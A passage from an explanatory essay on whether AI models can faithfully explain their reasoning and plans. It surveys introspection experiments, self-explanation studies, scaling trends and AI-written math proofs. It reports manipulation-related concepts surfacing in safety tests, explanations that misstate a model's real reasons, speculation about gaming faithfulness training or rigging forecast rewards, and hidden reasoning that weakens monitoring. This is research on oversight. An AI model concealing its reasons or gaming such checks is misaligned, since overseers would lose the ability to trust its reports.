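If these results hold up, models can describe much of what they use for deliberate reasoning, but most of their processing is automatic and they can't report it. That would be encouraging for explanations of plans, since planning often takes several steps of reasoning. It would also fit the addition case if the rough estimate is part of the automatic processing, though that is a guess.

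But a model may not report everything it could. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output contained no such reasoning. The lens works mainly for ideas that can be named with a single token, and its list of words doesn't show how the ideas are related. "Queen", "trapped" and "sacrifice" could describe a plan to trap the opponent's queen or the danger of losing one's own.

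Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and the improvement mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the representations that the training had added. This suggests that a model's reports and choices rely partly on the same representations. Training a planner to explain itself might therefore make its explanations more faithful by changing how it plans.

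### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

A correct explanation may be only a good guess. Someone who had read about the stocking experiment could explain the shoppers' choices better than the shoppers could, without having been there. To rule out such guesses, researchers test whether a model has privileged access, which is information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

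In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict properties of their own responses without producing the responses. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. It might have done so by silently working out the response and reading off the property, which would reveal nothing about its reasons. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a negative result from Song and colleagues, who asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

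In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can notice a change to its activations. He recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection immediately, before its own output could have revealed the idea.

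Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, the models made no false reports in 100 trials, which is still consistent with a false-report rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented other details in their replies, such as how intense the thought felt.

Another of his experiments tested something closer to explaining a past choice. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model later said it had been an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its account of what it had meant depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text it could read back.

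Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate success and no false reports. The ability was strongest when a model was in its assistant role, so they attribute it largely to the later training that taught the model that role. Direct training also helps. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a fairly small model learned to name injected concepts that were not in its training examples.

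To test whether models can report why they prefer one option to another, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Each character made one type of decision, such as which flat to buy, and gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to each of five attributes. The character chose the option o with the higher score:

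score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here ω₁ is the weight on the first attribute and o₁ is the option's value for it. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that the trained models actually applied, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They measured the agreement between the estimated and reported weights with a correlation, where 1 would be perfect.

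| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, also trained to report weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense about flats can't explain the result, because the original models did so badly. Still, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. The further training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled.

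Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. A model that learns from thousands of choices might also learn to describe the chooser, and another model might learn to do the same from the same examples. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this possibility on a different task. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour.

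Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained a model to take a direction from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and describe the kind of text that activates it. An automated procedure produced the correct descriptions, and another language model scored from 0 to 100 how closely each answer matched them.

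| Model giving the descriptions | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, trained | 76 |
| Two close relatives of it, trained | 77 and 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70 |
| A Llama model about nine times as large, trained | 64 |
| The same large model, with its activations first matched to the small one's | 74 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known direction | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself, without training | 40 |

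Li and colleagues count this as privileged access because the model explained itself better than a much larger one did. But two sibling models did equally well, and matching the activations closed most of the gap for the large model. The advantage seems to come from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The researchers also gave the model the activations to describe, so it didn't have to find the relevant ones itself.

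That makes the result relevant to AlphaZero. A separate language model might learn to describe a planner's activity well if someone first matched the two systems' internal representations, as Bhaskar and colleagues tried to do when they connected a language model to Leela.

### Explanations that help a reader predict

An incomplete explanation can still help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that researchers should directly measure how much explanations help with such predictions, partly because planted hints sway newer models less easily.

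They had 18 models answer and explain yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Other models, acting as readers, then tried to predict the answer to a similar question that differed in one or two details. Each reader made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation supplied:

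(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is a third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency limited its highest possible score to 78%.

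These are real gains, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every reader to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the principle evidently hadn't decided its choice.

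Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, a small advantage that the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. For every family, the substitutes gave readers at least 88% of the benefit of the original explanations, so most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could also supply, which hardly matters to a reader who only wants to predict the model.

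*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as readers of the explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Karvonen and colleagues found much less benefit when they studied unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, a program contained a function that returned a random whole number. Its inputs were called "max" and "min", but it added "min" to the random part, so inputs of 10 and 2 produced numbers from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it got the range wrong in only 1 of 30. The misleading names had caused the error, and an explanation that identified them as the cause would have let a reader predict the effect of changing them.

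The researchers also let Claude Opus 4.8 consult three tools that translate a model's activations into readable descriptions. None of the tools helped it predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's descriptions included the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

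When a model was trained to explain its own behaviour in these cases, its explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong reader could probably have made a fair prediction from the conversation alone. The patients in the other study differed in a few listed details, so an explanation that named the important details was easier to write and use.

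### Forecasting what a plan will do

A language model can forecast a plan's effects correctly even if the forecast played no part in its choice of plan. It can also explain its choice faithfully when it relied on a wrong forecast. Suppose a language model managing a computer deletes a folder and explains that it expected this to free 40 gigabytes and affect nothing else. That night a backup fails because it needed the folder. The forecast was wrong, but the explanation was faithful if the model did delete the folder because of that forecast.

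Tests that use hints, injected thoughts or counterfactual simulation don't measure whether a model can forecast the consequences of its plans. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to predict what they would do after a change to the prompt, but not what those actions would cause. QUEEN's lines of play are closer to such forecasts, because a chess program can check where they lead.

A direct test would record the model's forecast before it acts and compare the forecast with what happens. The forecast would have to be specific, since a prediction that deleting a folder will "free some space" is almost impossible to get wrong. To find out whether the forecast influenced the choice, researchers could change one consequence and keep everything else the same. For example, they could make a backup depend on the folder, tell the model so, and check whether it predicts that deleting the folder would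 break the backup and leaves the folder in place.

Forecasts have one advantage over reasons as a training target, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Trainers could reward a model for accurate forecasts, much as they use the results of games to train AlphaZero's value estimates. But this would work only for consequences that someone observes and thinks to ask about, so it would not have saved the grandmother's music collection. If the same model makes the forecast and takes the action, it can also earn the reward by making the forecast come true, as in the story of the patient who despaired.

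## Whether the gap narrows as systems grow

Most of the results so far describe one system at one time. The planners that worried Yudkowsky and Soares would be far more capable than these systems, so it matters whether explanations get better or worse as systems grow.

### Three gaps that can move separately

A system may foresee a consequence that it can't put into words, as AlphaZero might with the trapped queen. It may be able to describe the consequence but leave it out. Or it may state the consequence in a report that people can't follow. As systems grow, one of these gaps could narrow while another widens.

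Suppose a plan has 100 consequences that matter to the people it affects. A small planner foresees 60 of them and reports 80% of those, and its listeners understand 90% of the report, so they learn of about 43 (100 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90). A larger planner foresees 95 and also reports 80%, but its plans are subtler and its listeners understand only half the report. They learn of 38 (100 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50), fewer than the small planner's listeners, even though the larger planner foresees many more.

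| Planner | Foreseen | Share reported | Share understood | Listeners learn | Foreseen, but listeners don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 80% | 90% | 43 | 17 |
| Large | 95 | 80% | 50% | 38 | 57 |
| Large, with clearer reports | 95 | 80% | 60% | 46 | 49 |

In these invented figures, listeners to the planner in the last row learn more than listeners to the small planner, but they also miss far more of what their planner foresees. The figures fit both the claim that the gap is closing, which may mean that listeners know more than they used to, and the claim that it is widening, which may mean that the planner is pulling further ahead of them.

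The share reported could also stay at 80% while the reason for the missing fifth changes. The small planner might omit a fifth of what it foresees only because it lacks the words, while the large one might have the words and withhold a fifth anyway. Teaching a planner more language would help only in the first case.

### Detecting a flaw and saying what it is

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured something close to the gap between what a model can detect and what it can put into words. They trained five language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and write a criticism identifying the flaw. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary says the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism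 is that the summary should mention the video game. Each model learned all these tasks together, so any information it used to judge a summary should also have been available when it wrote a criticism.

To compare the two abilities, the researchers had a model write two summaries and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each summary had a flaw. For the second, the model criticised both summaries, people rated how serious each criticism was, and the researchers picked the summary with the less serious one. If the first method picks better summaries, the model is responding to problems that it doesn't explain.

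The judgements picked better summaries than the criticisms did, by about the same margin for weak and strong models. The criticisms were the better guide for adding two six-digit numbers. On most of the simpler tasks, the judgements may have become less useful relative to the criticisms as models improved, though on a reading test they became more useful. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their criticisms.

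Some of that knowledge may not be worth reporting. A model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed without finding a flaw. The people who rated the summaries also missed many problems, so the comparison depends on unreliable ratings.

Larger models did write more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. In another test, people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other people found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the best model's criticisms. Even so, the amount that models detected but didn't explain had not clearly shrunk with scale. The models had learned only by imitating human examples, and the team didn't know whether the improvement would hold up under reinforcement learning, which has since become a standard part of training.

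### Written reasoning that the model doesn't need

A year later, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether models depend on the reasoning they write by comparing their answers with and without a chain of thought. If the answer is the same either way, the model probably didn't need the chain of thought to reach it.

How much the answers depended on the chain of thought varied a great deal between subjects. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers to algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions. One algebra problem asked what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the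 wrong number and got 6%. That was not one of the choices, so it picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets of questions. Lanham and colleagues described this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little from writing out their reasoning, probably because they couldn't use it well. The researchers then tested the models on sums of different lengths. Larger models depended less on their written working at every level of difficulty, but models of any given size depended on it more when the sums were harder.

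This makes the size trend hard to interpret, because the same question is easier for a larger model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports the same trend in Meta's Llama 2 models, but also finds that the measure follows accuracy so closely that it may be too crude to capture faithfulness.

How often a chain of thought changes a model's answers depends partly on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right without a chain of thought and 95% right with one. An answer can change only if at least one of the two versions is wrong, so at most 15% of its answers can change. If a weaker model goes from 40% to 70%, at least 30% of its answers must change. If faithfulness is measured by how often answers change, the weaker model will look more faithful, however well either model describes its reasoning.

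A model can also describe its reasoning correctly without depending on the description. A mathematician who sees the answer at once and then writes down the steps may still explain correctly why it is right, and perhaps how they saw it. So these results are evidence that larger models do more of their work without writing it down, at least on questions that are easy for them, but weaker evidence that what they write is false.

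### Explanations compared across 75 models

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison across model sizes, suggests the opposite. It tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each test inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

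In one question, the text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the task is to judge whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, a detail that was also in the original text.

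Counting how often explanations mention the words that changed an answer isn't enough, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. A better measure also penalises explanations for mentioning words that made no difference. Let T be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of influential words for each word that made no difference. The correlation between influence and mention is then:

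φ = √k·(T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

If a model has T = 0.6 and F = 0.2, and the inserted words change its answer half the time, k is 1 and the correlation is 0.41. If they change its answer about once in a hundred times, k is about 0.01 and the correlation falls to 0.10, although the explanations are no better or worse. This could distort a comparison across sizes if larger models change their answers less often. In one of the three sets of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter model.

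Siegel and colleagues therefore added a measure that doesn't depend on k. They asked for explanations of several lengths, plotted T against F for each length, and measured the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for explanations that contain no information about which words mattered and 1 for perfect ones. With a single length, it would be 0.5 + (T − F)/2, which is 0.7 in the example for any k.

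By this measure, larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. All the measures also rose with accuracy on the questions. These results are good evidence that growth doesn't make explanations worse in general, because they cover many models and the trend appears within families, whose members have similar training.

The questions were about common sense, though, and for an accurate model, the explanation that sounds right to people will usually also be the true one. Siegel and colleagues warn that if models tend to conceal reasons people would object to, results on such questions could systematically overestimate how faithful the models are. A random adjective is also a very small part of what someone would want to know about a plan.

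Newer studies suggest that the improvement with size may level off. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help readers predict a model's behavior. Across six Qwen 3 models, the explanations helped more with each increase in size, and the Gemma 3 family also improved with size. Models from companies that don't publish their parameters showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer made only a limited difference. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest level of ability, size no longer predicts much about how well models explain themselves.

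Young found almost no relationship between the size of the 12 reasoning models and how often they acknowledged a hint. Size, measured by active parameters (those a model uses for each word), accounted for about 7% of the variation. GPT-OSS-120B has 5.1 billion active parameters and acknowledged hints 85% of the time, while QwQ-32B has 32 billion and acknowledged them 56% of the time.

Comparing twelve models from different developers can't rule out an effect of size, because their training differs in many other ways. The two OLMo models allow a fairer comparison, although they belong to slightly different versions. The larger acknowledged 81% of hints and the smaller 57%. The differences between developers are so large that training probably matters more than size for this kind of honesty, at least among models that can already reason fairly well.

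### Training aimed at the explanation

If training matters that much, developers may be able to improve explanations directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the insertion test into a training reward. The model answers a question with and without an added detail, and explains each answer. The reward encourages it to mention the detail if, and only if, the detail changed its answer.

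*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training generally made explanations more faithful, including on other classification tasks and in other explanation styles. A separate technical method identified the important words for the training examples, and most of the explanations involved only one word. The study did not establish whether the improved explanations helped people predict the model's behavior.

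The method may be hard to extend to plans, because adding a single consequence to a plan without changing others is much harder than adding the word "greyish" to a sentence. Models could also learn to pass the test without becoming more honest. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words the test inserts. More worryingly, a model trained for both faithful explanations and human approval might be honest except where people would dislike its real reasons. Its average score could then rise with every round of training while the gap between what it can report and what it does report grew in the cases that matter most.

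### Proofs that people can check but not follow

By far the best recent evidence about the gap between a report and what people can follow comes from mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a computer can check it. A complete Lean proof omits no step, so any difficulty in following it comes from understanding the report rather than from gaps in it. Although a proof isn't a plan, people face a similar problem with both when the system that produced them is far more capable than its readers.

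In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its models had produced the arguments, and its staff had helped write the papers and the Lean proofs. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

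A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the argument in the paper didn't match the Lean code that the computer had checked, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician could master the paper and still not understand the proof that the computer had verified. Similarly, a listener who accepts a planner's rationalisation still doesn't understand how it chose the plan.

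On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI supplied the prompts and a summary of the attempts for only ten of the results, so people had very little information about how the model had found the rest.

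Many readers complained about the writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems because solutions usually bring new understanding, and that OpenAI had collected the solutions without supplying the understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that, before the October release, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of their subject.

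Not everyone found the proofs alien. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized a trick of his own in the solutions to two problems that had almost nothing else in common. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative", but he could tell what the model was doing.

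This fits Stan Letovsky's research on how programmers make sense of unfamiliar code. Part of that work, which he did in the 1980s, modelled how people recognise familiar patterns. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that some of what he learned will also apply to proofs, since proofs and programs have a deep formal connection. By that standard, Sauer had an advantage because he had invented the pattern, whereas someone who didn't know his trick would have seen a long series of correct steps.

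A result announced in the autumn shows even more clearly that people can trust a proof without claiming to fully understand it. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem by showing that a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the accompanying 1,147-page proof, "we do not claim to fully understand". This proof also builds on work by a person, Tadeusz Balaban, who developed its main techniques in the 1980s.

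On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran the code through several checking programs the next day and found every step valid. *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a mathematician's commentary published by CNA, puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 70 years to read at ten pages a day.

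As with Deep Blue's tree, the length of that proof doesn't show that the theorem needs a long explanation. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, people will have an argument less than a hundredth as long. (CNA describes Alpöge's result as the generalised hypothesis, so the two proofs may not cover exactly the same ground.)

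People can also use results that they don't understand. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of October's results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had removed technical obstacles from his work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which had not been verified.

These reactions come from the first weeks after each announcement, and mathematicians often need years to absorb a major proof by a person. Some of the trouble is bad writing, which better training or a human editor could fix. The episode still shows that a system can produce correct results much faster than people can absorb them, even when they can inspect every step.

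### The case that the gap closes

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learned from what people wrote, so their plans are more likely to use ideas that people already have, and there is less to translate. The Sauer and Balaban examples support this, because even results that shocked mathematicians relied on human techniques. According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof in large part a victory for human mathematics for the same reason, though she also insisted that mathematicians need to know why a result is true.

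Developers have also put much more effort into getting correct answers than into explaining them. QUEEN went from fluent nonsense to fairly good chess explanations in seven rounds of training. If explanations of proofs and plans are bad mainly because nobody has rewarded good ones, they could improve quickly once somebody does.

AI helpers could narrow the remaining gap. A person doesn't have to read 1,147 pages if a helper can find the three that the argument depends on and answer questions about them. The hidden-flaw experiment found a clear benefit from a much simpler form of help, and debate would add an opponent with a reason to point out what the planner left out. But a helper may miss the problem unless it is capable enough to understand the plan, and people would then have to decide whether to believe what such a capable helper tells them.

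Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety, has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas in all 372 results to do new things, some of them practical, if and when they understood them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) treats this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. The alternative, he writes, is to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. Progress would then continue, but people could benefit without the gap between them and the systems closing, so there would be less pressure to close it.

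### The case that it widens

Training that rewards only results may instead widen the gap. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that language models used to learn almost entirely from text that people had written or judged, which favoured readable reasoning. Reasoning models learn largely from whether their final answers are correct. As developers do more of this training, a model could drift towards reasoning that works well but that people can't read, because readability doesn't affect the reward. It didn't affect AlphaZero's reward either.

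Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Safety researchers are also concerned about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word, because each extra pass can do work that leaves no written trace. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of this design in Astra alarmed several experts, chiefly because other companies might copy it and take it further until a model's reasoning was completely hidden.

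Human capacity changes much more slowly than AI systems do. A mathematician in 2030 will read at about the same speed as one today, while a model may produce far more proofs. Better explanations help a person learn more in an hour, but if that improvement has a limit, people will fall further behind as the output grows. People tend to use stronger systems for harder problems. Explanations could therefore improve on every fixed question, as Siegel and colleagues found, and still get worse on the questions people bring to the newest system.

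### Results that would tell them apart

The two cases make different predictions about measurements that researchers could repeat on each new generation of systems:

| Measurement | If the gap closes | If it widens |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model detects a flaw but can't identify it | Less often as models improve | As often, or more |
| Accuracy when meaningless dots replace the written reasoning | Stays well below accuracy with the reasoning | Comes close to it, even on hard problems |
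| How well explanations help people predict a system on problems at the edge of its ability | Better with each generation | No better, though explanations of easy problems improve |
| Time from a verified proof to an account that specialists can use | Shorter | Longer, with a growing backlog |

Lanham and colleagues ran the test with dots in 2023 and found that the extra space alone didn't make the model more accurate. The result may differ for newer models, especially looped ones. To separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of easier problems, researchers would have to choose problems that are equally hard for each model.

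The October manuscripts would allow a direct test of the last prediction. Researchers could give some mathematicians an original paper and others a version rewritten by an AI to teach the main idea, then ask both groups to solve a related problem that neither version covers. If the second group did much better, poor writing would explain much of the trouble. Repeating the test with proofs from later models would show whether the rewritten versions were improving as fast as the proofs became harder to follow.
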